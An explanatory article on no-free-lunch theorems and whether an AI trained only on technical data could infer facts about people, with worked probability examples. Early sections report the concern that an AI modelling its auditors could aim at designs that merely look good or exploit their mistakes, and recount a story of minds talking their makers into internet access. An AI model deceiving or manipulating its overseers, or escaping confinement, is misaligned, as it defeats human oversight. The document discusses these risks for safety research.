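# No-free-lunch theorems and what can be inferred about people from sparse data

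## What is being claimed about inferring human facts from little data?

No-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results about the limits of learning and search. In one version, no method does better than any other on average across all possible problems, counted equally. In another, every method fails on some problem. This is why a learner needs assumptions as well as data. The theorems also come up in an AI safety debate about whether a very capable AI system trained only on scientific and technical material could work out what people are like.

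Suppose, for example, that a learner receives only the design files of a machine, with no pictures of its makers or text about them. The drawings show a control panel with ten keys in two groups of five. How many fingers do the makers have on each hand?

The files are *technical data*, meaning scientific measurements, engineering records, code and designs rather than text or images about people. If the makers are human, their number of fingers is a *human fact*, a fact about people's bodies, minds, languages, customs or history. It is also a *contingent fact*, meaning that the laws of nature allowed other outcomes and history settled on one. Unlike the melting point of the metal in the keys, having five fingers doesn't follow from physics, and some people have six.

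### Why anyone would withhold data about people

Much research on making advanced AI safe assumes a system that learns what people want or approve of. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) called for more work on systems that don't rely on this knowledge. Their central example is an AI system that designs the mass transit network of a new city. Engineers first run it on invented city data, and the designs look good. If the system has no model of people, this is decent evidence that the designs are good, because the system had no way to aim at looking good to the engineers. If it does model the people who will judge its work, it may have found a design that only wins their approval, since a bad design that looks good may be easier to find than a good one.

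Kumar and Garrabrant frame the argument in terms of mutual information, which is how many bits of information you gain, on average, about one thing by learning another. The more mutual information there is between the system's outputs and its auditors' judgement, the less independent the audit. They also worry that a bug could more easily lead to manipulation in a system with a good psychological model of people, because such a system could predict people's mistakes and the loopholes they will overlook. They do not call these arguments decisive, and they concede a large drawback, which is that it is hard to specify a useful task without any reference to what people want.

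One concrete version of the idea is called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems from those fields and inspect its internal workings to check that it reasons about nothing else. Such a system might still do very valuable work, for instance on protein folding. The closest existing projects have a different purpose. Polymathic AI, the subject of the Simons Foundation's *Building an AI That Understands the Universe* (2026), builds large models for fields from astrophysics to molecular biology. Its leader, Shirley Ho, wanted models with the grounding in physical reality that she found missing in chatbots, and she does not give safety as a reason.

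Any safety the proposal provides depends on the AI not learning the withheld facts. Deleting every text about people removes the direct source, but a good enough learner might infer the facts from what remains. Kumar and Garrabrant noticed this problem themselves, since even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever designed them. In *Side-channels*, the researcher known as davidad describes a much stricter standard, under which the training inputs must be just as likely in a universe where octopus minds of a different chemistry built the AI and atoms followed different physics. Records of a program playing the board game Go against itself come close to passing. The control panel fails because octopuses would presumably have arranged the keys differently, and almost any real measurement fails because it depends on how real atoms behave. A training set of ordinary science and engineering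 therefore still contains some human traces, and how much a learner could infer from them is an open question.

### "That Alien Message"

The best-known statement that very little data could be enough is a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI. It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our scale. One night, stars begin to change brightness, one per second, each jumping up or down by a factor of exactly 256. People read the changes as a string of bits, which is redundant enough to reveal its layout. The bits fall into groups of 32, and the pattern roughly repeats every 16,384 bits, so the groups form rows of 512. The stars stop changing after 4,194,304 bits, which takes about a month and a half.

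Physicists and cryptographers then spend ten years on this one grid. To guard against fooling themselves, they show bright students only the first 32 rows and score the students' models on the other 224. Two theories survive, one of which treats the grid as a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. When a second grid arrives, small movements of those objects explain it. The third grid contains information about acceleration and requires a major revision. The fifth looks almost exactly as expected.

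Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. In an often-quoted passage, he writes that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. The theory would be a hypothesis under direct consideration, though perhaps not the leading one. The superintelligence might even guess it from the first frame if it saw how a blade of grass bends. He has in mind a Bayesian superintelligence, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis and revises them all by the rules of probability as data come in. He is optimistic because the physics of our universe "is not that complicated in an absolute sense", so a mind could consider the right equations before it had much evidence for them. The physicist who writes as titotal replies that the frames do not contain the evidence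 needed for the inference.

*That Alien Message* acknowledges limits on what can be learned from data. One more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. A redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version, and a bit conveys nothing about a quantity with which it has exactly zero correlation across the worlds the learner thinks probable. Yudkowsky argues that these limits are far above anything people have achieved, and he illustrates them with infinite computing power and a simulation of every universe with simple physics.

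The webcam passage is about physics, and its claim is hard to extend to people. Unlike the fall of an apple, the number of fingers on a hand doesn't follow from any short law that anyone knows of. By the end of the story, the humans understand the aliens' psychology well enough to talk them into granting internet access, but by then they have seen millennia of frames picturing their makers, who move objects with tentacles and make signs. Nothing in the story shows anyone inferring what the makers are like from technical data alone.

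### The no-free-lunch objection

The opposing claim is that no-free-lunch theorems rule out such inferences. The argument is that if no method beats any other across all possible worlds, then no system, however intelligent, can infer facts about the designers from a few design files.

In this form the claim extends an argument against general intelligence. François Chollet, who created the Keras software for neural networks, used the theorem to argue that intelligence is never general. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes and disputes that passage. Some people go on to conclude that worries about advanced AI are overblown, according to AISafety.info's *what are the no free lunch theorems*. *I’ve updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* (2022) makes a more similar claim, applying the theorem to what a sealed-off system could learn from random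 hardware errors, which are very different from technical data.

### What a prior does

The control panel example shows where the theorems could limit inference. A *prior* is the set of probabilities that a learner gives to the possibilities before it sees the data. A learner might allow for three to eight fingers on a hand and give each of the six numbers a probability of 1/6. It can't infer the number from a panel unless it also has probabilities for how panels depend on hands. It might expect that 60 percent of the time, makers put as many keys in a group as they have fingers on a hand, and that they choose each of the other five sizes 8 percent of the time.

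Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, then works as follows. For each number of fingers, multiply its prior probability by the probability it gives to the panel that the learner saw, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. The 1/6 is the same for every number and cancels, which leaves

P(five fingers | groups of five) = 0.60 / (0.60 + 5 × 0.08) = 0.60.

The first drawing raised the learner's probability from 17 percent to 60 percent. A second machine from the same species, whose designers worked independently and also chose groups of five, raises it to 0.36 / (0.36 + 5 × 0.0064), or about 92 percent. A copy of the first drawing would add nothing, as with the redundant message above.

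If we change one assumption, so that the learner treats every combination of hands and panels as equally likely, it has a *uniform prior*, which gives every possible function, sequence or world the same probability. A group of five keys is then exactly as probable for three-fingered makers as for five-fingered ones, so the answer stays at 1/6 however many drawings the learner sees. The first calculation also gave equal odds to each number of fingers, and the learner could still learn from the drawings. Here it can't, because it gives equal odds to every way in which fingers and keys might be related.

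The belief that panels tend to fit hands is an example of *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. The drawing fits both five-fingered makers who gave each finger a key and three-fingered makers who liked the number five, and logic alone cannot settle which is right. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) starts from the same observation that deduction alone does not establish any relationship between data a learner has seen and data it has not, so any prediction rests on structural assumptions.

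A prior is one form of inductive bias, but other forms are not written as probabilities. For years, the usual neural network for images processed a picture through a small sliding window, so shifting an object a few pixels made no difference to the result, and the network did not have to learn this from examples. A bias can also come from earlier data. In the Simons Foundation's *These New AI Models Are Trained on Physics, Not Words* (2025), Ho likens a model with experience of many physical systems to a person who has met many people and so already has some idea of what a new friend will be like.

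A *well-matched prior* is one that gives high probability to the kinds of regularity the real world has. The learner in the first calculation has such a prior if makers do tend to fit their controls to their hands. If they do not, the same arithmetic will lead the learner to a confident but wrong conclusion.

### Three ways to fail

Quite different reasons could keep a learner from inferring how many fingers humans have, and arguments about superintelligence often conflate them. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, usefully separates them.

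The data may contain no evidence about the fact in question, in which case different data would help but greater intelligence would not. In the essay's example, if someone mentions three siblings and gives the sex of the first two, no intelligence can deduce the sex of the third. Likewise, if the makers of a machine run it by voice and assemble it with robots, its design files may have no connection with their hands. Singling out one of six equally likely numbers takes about 2.6 bits of information, and a file of many gigabytes can contain none of that information.

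The evidence may also be sufficient but the computation infeasible. A map determines the shortest route through a couple of hundred cities, but finding it by trying every route would take longer than the universe will last. Similarly, if the design files were encrypted, a learner that could try every possible key would recognise the one that produced drawings and could then count the buttons, but with a modern cipher no physical computer could complete the search. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* bases its main argument on this kind of obstacle. Its author is willing to suppose that three frames of an apple contain enough information to discover gravity, but doubts that any system starting from no knowledge could do so, because each inference has to build on earlier ones and the steps take time.

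The remaining obstacle is the lack of a justified prior, and it is the only one that no-free-lunch theorems are about. Steven Byrnes's *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* describes an unknown function whose every value was set by a secret die roll, so learning one value gives no hint about the next. A learner with a uniform prior treats the whole world that way, and neither faster hardware nor more observed rolls would help it predict the rest. The theorems do not measure how many bits about hands a particular drawing contains, or how many steps it would take to extract them. Someone who claims that the makers' fingers are unrecoverable because nothing in the files depends on them may well be right, but has to show it from the files.

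A learner can overcome this last obstacle only by having an inductive bias that suits its world. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* objects that such a bias is a kind of built-in knowledge, which "has to come from somewhere".

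## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove?

A short counting argument proves that a learner needs some bias of this kind. Ebtekar and colleagues give it for the simplest case, with a finite number of possible inputs and outputs.

### Counting the functions that fit the data

Suppose an unknown function assigns one of k outputs to each of n inputs. You can picture the function as a table with n rows and one output in each row. Any row can hold any output, so there are k^n possible tables. The learner sees m of the rows and has to predict the output in one of the others.

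The m rows the learner has seen rule out every table that disagrees with them. The remaining tables all match on those rows but can have any of the k outputs in each of the other n − m rows, so there are k^(n−m) of them. If we also fix the output in one unseen row, n − m − 1 rows are still open, so k^(n−m−1) of the remaining tables have that output there. This count is the same for every output, so at every unseen input, each of the k possible predictions is correct for exactly 1/k of the functions that fit the data.

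Ebtekar and colleagues work through an example with 19 inputs and 19 outputs, both numbered from 0 to 18. The learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11 and has to guess f(0). Most people would guess 0, on the theory that f(x) = x. The other 16 inputs could each have any of the 19 outputs, so 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the data. Each possible value of f(0), including 0, occurs in exactly 19^15 of them (about 15 quintillion).

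Nearly all of these functions are patternless lists of numbers, but excluding them would not determine f(0), because f(x) = x is not the only rule that fits the data. In arithmetic that wraps round at 19, as a clock's does at 12, the formula x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits, because the product is zero at 4, 8 and 11. Its value at 0 is 9. Allowing only polynomials with powers up to x³ does not help either. There are 130,321 of them, 19 fit the three observations, and those 19 give each possible value of f(0) exactly once.

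According to learning theory, it is better to choose from a smaller family of functions, which is less likely to fit by accident. There are 361 straight lines, ax + b, but there are also 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, including the rival formula. Ebtekar and colleagues admit that picking this second family may feel like cheating, since they built it from the rival formula after fixing the data, but they point out that the situation is symmetrical without our intuitive preference for lines. A learner who fits lines does well if the truth is f(x) = x and badly if it is the rival formula, and the reverse is true for a learner who fits the other family. A general preference for low powers is not safe either, because it does terribly on the function that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten, which is also easy to describe.

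A Bayesian with a uniform prior does no better here than with the control panel. Each observation eliminates the functions that contradict it and leaves the rest equally probable. After three observations, the learner's probability for f(0) = 0 is 19^15/19^16, or 1/19, the same as before any data. Even after the learner has seen 18 of the 19 values, each equal to its input, 19 functions remain, one for each possible last value, and the learner still gives the obvious answer a probability of 1/19.

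Scientists often propose a hypothesis and then test it on data they have held back. This also fails if the hypotheses are chosen at random. Suppose the learner randomly picks one of the functions that fit the original data and checks it against three more inputs. The function passes with probability 1/19^3, or 1 in 6,859, so the learner will probably find one that passes within 10,000 attempts. That function is still no better than a random guess on the remaining 13 inputs.

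The counting covers every learning method, including plainly unreasonable ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with a bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty or not on each of three mornings. A learning algorithm is any rule that predicts whether each bowl will be tasty, given the earlier ones. There are 128 such rules and eight possible histories. Every rule gets all three predictions right in one history, two in three histories, one in another three, and none in the remaining history.

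For any rule and any pattern of hits and misses, exactly one history produces that pattern, because you can build the history morning by morning, making each bowl match or contradict the rule's prediction as the pattern requires. So a rule that predicts the past will continue, a rule that predicts it will reverse and a rule that always predicts a tasty bowl all have the same record over the eight histories.

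### Wolpert's theorem for prediction

The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that deduction can't take us from seen cases to unseen ones. The mathematical version that people usually cite is David Wolpert's, which is about supervised learning, where a learner gets examples of inputs with their outputs and has to predict the outputs for other inputs. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) showed that for any two algorithms A and B there are, loosely speaking, as many target functions on which A has the lower expected error as on which B does.

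The quotation marks are Wolpert's, and they matter because the comparison weights each win by its size. A could win narrowly on many functions and B by a wide margin on a few, and their totals would still be equal.

The simplest form of the theorem also has three conditions, according to the website *No Free Lunch Theorems*: the data has no noise, the score is the share of wrong answers, and only errors on inputs outside the training set count.

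The theorems are restricted to unseen inputs because a learner can always do better on inputs it has already seen by remembering them. In the example above, a learner that remembered three of the 19 values and guessed randomly elsewhere would be wrong on about 80 percent of all inputs, against 95 percent for one that guessed everywhere. Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that he wanted to remove this uninteresting advantage. Most of learning theory counts all inputs, seen or not, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think Wolpert's choice is clearly better when the data are noisy, since a learner then still has something to estimate at inputs it has seen. The restriction makes no difference for the control panel, because the learner has never seen the makers' hands and so is already dealing with an unseen case.

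Wolpert notes, as do Sterkenburg and Grünwald, that the theorem can fail for scores other than a plain count of errors. Suppose that a guess is scored by its squared distance from the truth, and that all 19 values are equally likely. A learner that always answers 9 then has an average squared error of 30, and one that always answers 0 has an average of 111. So some methods beat others even when every value is equally likely. The advantage doesn't come from the data, though, because the learner could have chosen 9 before seeing any.

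By contrast, the distribution of the inputs doesn't matter. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain, Wolpert's original theorem allows any distribution over inputs and averages uniformly only over the possible assignments of outputs to them. A learner therefore can't get around the theorem by receiving typical or conveniently spaced examples.

Wolpert derives the theorem from a more general formula. In a simplified form, with accuracy in place of cost, it is

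expected accuracy = Σ P(h | d) × P(f | d) × M(h, f),

where the sum runs over all pairs of functions h and f. Here d is the data. P(h | d) is the probability that the learner, given these data, settles on the guess h, and P(f | d) is the probability that the true function is f. M(h, f) is the fraction of unseen inputs on which the two agree. The first factor describes only the learner and the second only the world, so the learner's accuracy depends on how well they line up.

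If every function that fits the data is equally probable, any guess h matches the truth on average on 1/k of the unseen inputs, by the same counting as before, so the sum is 1/k for every learner. The formula still holds for any other P(f | d), but the learners' accuracies may differ. Wolpert considers this the important part. He writes that the theorems in no sense recommend a uniform distribution, which he uses as a tool for comparing algorithms.

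### Why the theorem about search is a different result

Many people who cite "the" no-free-lunch theorem mean a result about optimization. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) study algorithms that look for the lowest or highest value of an unknown function by trying one point after another. The function might give the cost of each possible factory layout. An algorithm here is a rule that uses the points tried so far and their values to pick a new one. They prove that the probability of seeing any given sequence of values after m tries, averaged over all possible functions, is the same for every such algorithm. So no algorithm does better on average than another on any measure of success that depends only on the values found.

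The 19-by-19 example again gives a short proof. For any search rule, we can count the functions that produce a given sequence of three values, say 5, 2 and 16. The rule determines the first point, where the function must have the value 5. Given that value, the rule determines the second point, where the function must have the value 2, and then the third, where it must have the value 16. This fixes three rows of the table and leaves the other 16 rows open, so exactly 19^16 functions produce the sequence, whatever the rule. An algorithm that always steps downhill therefore finds low values no faster, on average over all functions, than one that always steps uphill.

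Only new points count in the theorem for optimization, just as only unseen inputs count in the theorem for prediction. Wolpert and Macready adopt this convention because many practical algorithms waste tries by revisiting points. Their results don't cover running time.

The two theorems have a common source, which Toussaint (2024) expresses in *No Free Lunch* using mutual information. Under a uniform distribution over functions, the mutual information between a function's values at any two points is zero. A searcher therefore has no basis for choosing where to look next, and a predictor has no basis for its prediction. Toussaint calls the result almost trivial but finds it harder to decide what to make of it.

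Even so, the search theorem has little bearing on whether a learner can work out a fact from evidence. It averages over objective functions and compares the values that algorithms find, not how predictable those values were. A learner can predict well even when no search algorithm does better than another. Suppose exactly one of 19 closed boxes contains a coin, and each box is equally likely to hold it. Every order of opening the boxes takes ten openings on average to reach the coin, so no order is better than another. But a learner who has opened three empty boxes and predicts that the next will be empty is right 15 times out of 16, and once it finds the coin, it knows that every other box is empty.

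Someone who argues that an AI couldn't infer the makers' number of fingers from a drawing should cite Wolpert's 1996 theorem about prediction, because inferring that number is a prediction, not a search for a highest value.

### The worst-case version

A standard textbook, *Understanding Machine Learning* by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, contains a different kind of theorem, about learning to answer yes-or-no questions. Hirata (2025) has since formalized it in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*. Any learning algorithm given fewer examples than half the number of possible inputs will do badly on some distribution of examples. With probability at least 1/7, it will be wrong on at least 1/8 of cases from that distribution, even though some function gets every case right.

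Nearly every case of interest falls within the limit of half the inputs. For example, if 100 yes-or-no features describe each input, there are about 10^30 possible inputs, and no data set will ever contain half of them.

In the lecture notes *Lower Bounds / No Free Lunch*, Sutherland (2023), one of Ebtekar's co-authors, proves a closely related theorem with the same constants. The proof takes 2m equally likely inputs and labels each one yes or no by tossing a coin. The learner sees m examples, which cover at most half of the inputs, so at least half of the time a new case is one it hasn't seen. On unseen inputs it is right only half of the time, because their coin tosses had nothing to do with the ones it saw. Averaged over all the ways the coins could have fallen, its expected error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Each learner therefore has at least one set of labels on which its expected error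 is at least 1/4.

The last step is to turn an expected error of 1/4 into a lower bound on the probability of failure. Let p be the probability that the error is at least 1/8. The error is at most 1 in those cases and less than 1/8 in all others, so its average is at most p + (1 − p)/8. For this to reach 1/4, p must be at least 1/7.

The learner is chosen before the hard case, and a different learner may do well on the same case. A learner that ignores the data and always answers with the function that is correct there would make no errors on that case, but would do badly elsewhere. Sterkenburg and Grünwald mention an older argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that has the same structure. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can build a sequence by always adding the bit the program did not predict. The program is wrong every time, but the sequence is computable,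 since we can run the program and reverse its answers. Some other program therefore predicts the sequence perfectly.

Knowing that the true function belongs to a certain class helps only if the class is limited enough. Sutherland measures how limited a class is by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Her version of the theorem applies whenever the VC dimension is at least twice the number of examples. For larger samples she proves a weaker bound. If the VC dimension is d and there are m examples, then for every learner there is some distribution on which it has at least a 1 percent chance of an error above (d − 1)/(32m). This bound shrinks as the number of examples grows, and a class with a finite VC dimension is learnable.

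Wolpert's theorem and the theorem about search average over all possible worlds, most of which are nothing like ours. This is a common objection to no-free-lunch theorems, but it doesn't apply to the textbook theorem. The textbook proof uses an average to show that a hard case exists, and the theorem's conclusion is about that one case. To dismiss the textbook theorem, you would have to argue that the hard case for your learner isn't the world you live in.

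The worst-case theorems also don't support the idea that all learners are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe results that the philosopher Gordon Belot collected about predicting infinite sequences of bits. In these settings, for every learner there is a strictly better one, which succeeds in all the same cases and some others, so no learner is best.

### Cross-validation and its opposite

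Wolpert's favourite illustration of his theorem uses cross-validation, a standard way of choosing among learning methods. You hide part of the data, train each method on the rest, and check how well it predicts the hidden part. You repeat this with different parts hidden, then use the method with the best score. Anti-cross-validation is the same, except that you use the method with the worst score.

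Suppose the candidates in the 19-value example are a method that fits straight lines and a method that always predicts 7. If any one of the three observations is hidden, the line through the other two predicts it correctly, and 7 is wrong. Cross-validation therefore picks the straight-line method, which predicts f(0) = 0. Anti-cross-validation picks the method that failed every test, which predicts f(0) = 7. Each prediction agrees with 19^15 of the functions that fit the data.

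The tie holds in general because, once the list of candidates is fixed, cross-validation and anti-cross-validation are both rules that turn data into predictions, so Wolpert's theorem applies to both. He concedes that it is difficult to produce functions on which anti-cross-validation wins, and hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer it. He describes cross-validation as a formalization of the scientific method, since it tests theories on data that weren't used to make them. He thinks scientists who rely on it must be assuming something about which functions the world is likely to contain. Nobody has managed to state that assumption formally, and nobody argues about it, though people argue about most assumptions in the field. Cross-validation's good record doesn't justify relying on it, because past successes are also just data.

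Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the comparison is misleading. A method like cross-validation takes data and a list of candidates as inputs, and the user's assumptions go into the list. Learning theory can then justify cross-validation relative to that list, but not anti-cross-validation. They accept that any rule working from data alone must have a bias, but they object that Wolpert treats cross-validation as such a rule.

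This is a good defence of cross-validation, but the user still has to choose the candidates. Suppose the candidates are the 361 straight lines and the 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. In each family, the best fit to any two of the three observations correctly predicts the third. Both families therefore get a perfect score, but they give different values for f(0).

### What follows from the theorems

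*Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem*, a 2019 blog post, argues against citing Wolpert's 1996 paper for the claim that no single model can be best at everything, as many people in machine learning do. That claim is closer to the textbook theorem. The post sums up Wolpert's result as "You can't learn from data without making assumptions", which does follow strictly. A learner that predicts unseen cases better than chance must have an inductive bias, such as a prior, a restricted family of functions or a list of candidates.

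It doesn't follow that learning is impossible, or even that it takes much data. In the 19-value example, suppose that a learner gives f(x) = x a prior probability of 1 percent and spreads the other 99 percent evenly over all 19^19 functions. The three observations eliminate all but 1 in 6,859 of those functions, and f(x) = x survives. By Bayes's rule, its probability is now

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/6,859) = 0.986.

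Three observations have raised the probability the learner assigns to one formula from 1 percent to almost 99 percent, so it will predict f(0) = 0 with confidence. If it had given that initial 1 percent to the rival formula instead, the same observations would have led it to predict f(0) = 9 with equal confidence.

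## Why do critics say the theorems do not apply to our world?

Critics of the no-free-lunch objection accept the mathematics but reply that a learner only has to do well in the actual world, which is far more orderly than most possible worlds. Both sides developed their arguments in a dispute over whether AI could ever have general intelligence, and much of what they said is also relevant to what a learner could infer from a few design files.

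### Chollet's case against general intelligence

Chollet's 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* argues against the idea that an AI slightly better than people at general problem-solving could design a better AI, which could design a better one still, until AI far surpassed human intelligence. He wrote that the no-free-lunch theorem shows there is no such thing as general intelligence, because no problem-solving algorithm can beat chance across all possible problems. If intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm, he argued, we can only understand it relative to a specific problem.

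Besides citing the theorem, Chollet observes that every intelligent system we know of is specialised. Some programs play Go, others sort images into 10,000 categories, and an octopus's intelligence is suited to the life of an octopus. He asks whether a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would learn to use its eight limbs, since the brain has built-in expectations of grasping hands and of eyes on a moving head. He adds that children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence. On this view, greater intelligence always means a better fit to some class of problems, and nobody can increase it without limit in isolation from a body and a culture.

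This position is more careful than the claim that the theorem forbids clever inferences. For the control panel, it would mean that a learner has whatever inductive bias its history gave it, and that nothing guarantees this bias is suited to inferring hands from keys.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In his 2017 reply for MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, Yudkowsky grants that people would do badly in a universe where the future had no relation to the past that could be described compactly. But he argues that people can walk on the Moon, which natural selection never prepared them for, because the Moon has enough in common with the Earth. The next electron they measure there has the same charge as the last one. He agrees with Chollet that human intelligence depends on a class of problems, but thinks the class is very broad. He also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who calls the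 theorem trivial and says that citing it to show anything useful about the limits of AI "is not a promising sign".

Yudkowsky states the general argument in Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*. For every universe where some action gains you $5, there is another where the same action loses you $5, so no strategy comes out ahead across all of them. But our universe is much more ordered than one with randomly placed atoms, a claim that a team led by Micah Goldblum later tested on real data sets.

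He compares this with other results about what is impossible in general. No known method can quickly find the lowest-energy shape of every possible protein, yet the proteins in our cells fold reliably, because biology uses proteins that do. Similarly, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, but programmers can write programs they know will stop.

He also offers a test for arguments from these theorems. A human brain is a physical system, and it works. If a no-free-lunch theorem ruled out machine intelligence in general, the same reasoning would wrongly rule out brains. This is decisive against anyone who claims that the theorems make machine intelligence impossible. It has little force against Chollet, whose view that brains are specialised explains why they work. It also does not show how far a machine could surpass people. If no person could work out the makers'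 fingers from one drawing, the existence of brains is no reason to think that a machine could.

Yudkowsky concedes that some theorems of this kind do apply to our universe. The second law of thermodynamics can be seen as one, and according to standard physics it prohibits perpetual motion machines. Someone who wants to dismiss a particular theorem therefore has to show that one of its assumptions is false in our universe, not just say that our universe is a special case.

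### LeCun and Hassabis

The dispute resurfaced in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". He argued that people think of themselves as general because they can't imagine the problems beyond them. In the remarks Fast Company (2025) quotes, he appeals to "lots of mathematical arguments" but doesn't name one.

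Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, brought up the theorem. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he accepted that any practical, finite system needs some specialisation around what it is learning. He argued that brains and large AI models are nevertheless general because they approximate Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program. In his view, such a system could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

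LeCun and three co-authors responded a few months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They say that even if brains are roughly Turing-complete, which they doubt, real brains have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem against any definition of general intelligence that covers everything computable, and restate it in terms of energy, arguing that a system that divides a finite supply among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each.

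The theorem ignores resources and would hold even for a learner with unlimited energy, so the energy argument is separate from it. The energy argument is also weaker when tasks share skills, as when a system that learns arithmetic can use it in both bookkeeping and astronomy. Goldfeder and colleagues do not expect AI to be weak, and they want researchers to aim for systems that can quickly learn to beat people at anything important.

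Hassabis seems to disagree with LeCun's group mostly about what should be called "general". The appeal to Turing machines doesn't help much with inference from sparse data. A computer can represent any of the functions in the 19-value example, but that doesn't determine which one it should use to predict f(0).

### What a learner risks by expecting order

A coin with an unknown chance of heads shows how much an inductive bias can help a learner, and the harm it can do if it is wrong. Suppose the coin has landed heads ten times in a row. A learner with a uniform prior over sequences gives each of the 2,048 possible sequences of eleven flips the same probability. Two of them begin with ten heads, one ending in heads and the other in tails, so the learner gives the next flip a 1/2 chance of heads. As the MIRI reply points out, the learner would give the same probability after a thousand heads.

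Laplace's rule of succession starts from a different prior. It treats the coin's chance of heads as a fixed number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next flip is then

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After ten heads, this is 11/12. The rule doesn't favour heads, since after ten tails it would give tails the same 11/12.

Probabilities must add up to one, so if Laplace's rule gives some sequences more probability than the uniform prior does, it must give others less. We can compare the two using *log loss*, which is −log₂ of the probability a learner gave to what happened, measured in bits. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was 1/2 and 2 bits if it was 1/4. The uniform prior gives each flip a probability of 1/2, so it loses exactly 1,000 bits on every sequence of 1,000 flips.

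To find the loss for Laplace's rule, multiply its predictions for each flip in turn. For any sequence with k heads, the product is 1/(1,001 × C(1000, k)), where C(1000, k) is the number of orders in which k heads can occur among 1,000 flips. In effect, the rule gives each of the 1,001 possible numbers of heads the same probability and divides it equally among the orders. Its loss is

log₂ 1,001 + log₂ C(1000, k).

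The first term is about 10 bits however the coin lands. If the coin is fair, the second term averages 994 bits, so the total under Laplace's rule is 1,004 bits, about 4 more than under the uniform prior. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the second term averages 464 bits, so the total is 474, about 526 fewer than under the uniform prior.

If we count all possible sequences of 1,000 coin flips equally, Laplace's rule looks like a poor choice. It beats the uniform prior over sequences only when there are at most 459 heads or at least 541, which is true of about 1 percent of sequences. On the other 99 percent it does worse, but never by more than 5 bits.

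This imbalance strengthens the critics' case, because a learner can expect to benefit from Laplace's rule without being confident that the world is orderly. Suppose the learner thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the coin lands heads nine times in ten and a 99 percent chance that it is fair. On average, Laplace's rule then gains 0.01 × 526, or about 5.3 bits, from the first possibility and loses 0.99 × 4, or about 4 bits, from the second, so the rule is the better choice. A uniform prior over sequences is less open-minded than it may look, because it is equivalent to complete certainty that the coin is fair and that its flips are unrelated.

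Laplace's rule still misses most kinds of order. If the flips alternate between heads and tails, 500 of them are heads, and the rule loses about 5 bits more than the uniform prior. A person would spot the pattern within a few flips. Yudkowsky therefore ranks learners by how broad a range of orderly environments they can handle. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 ranks lowest, followed by Laplace's rule and then people.

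He uses the same comparison to answer Chollet's octopus example. The human brain's control of the body might be like the rule that always estimates 0.73, or like a version of Laplace's rule that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. This version also begins at 0.73, but after 1,000 flips with 70 heads its estimate falls to 0.13. Which description fits the brain is an empirical question, and the existence of a built-in bias doesn't tell us whether a learner can overcome it.

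Almost all of the 526 bits in the coin example come from repeating the same kind of event hundreds of times, so the example doesn't show that very little data is enough. After a single head, Laplace's rule gives another head a probability of only 2/3, and one control panel is more like a single flip than a thousand. To learn more from one panel, a learner needs more specific prior expectations about how makers design things.

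### A free lunch from simplicity

The learner at the top of Yudkowsky's ranking can find any pattern a short program can generate. Its prior relies on *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A string of a million ones has a very short program, but a record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. An *Occam prior* gives more probability to possibilities with shorter descriptions. The most general version is Solomonoff's universal prior, which adds up the contributions of all the programs that produce a string. Each extra bit of length halves a program's contribution.

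*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves that learners do not all perform equally well on average under this prior. In the paper's setting, every input is a string of n bits with a yes-or-no label, and the learner sees the labels of all but a fixed number k of the 2^n inputs. If n is large enough, some algorithm predicts the k unseen labels with an expected error below 1/2, which is better than chance.

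The proof needs a learner that exploits only one pattern. If every label the learner has seen is "yes", it predicts "yes" for the rest, and otherwise it does at least as well as chance. A program that prints "yes" forever is short and works for any number of inputs, so the function that is "yes" everywhere keeps a fixed share of the prior. Any other function that fits the data has an exception among the unseen inputs. Its program has to specify where that exception is, which takes more bits as the number of inputs grows, so its share shrinks towards zero.

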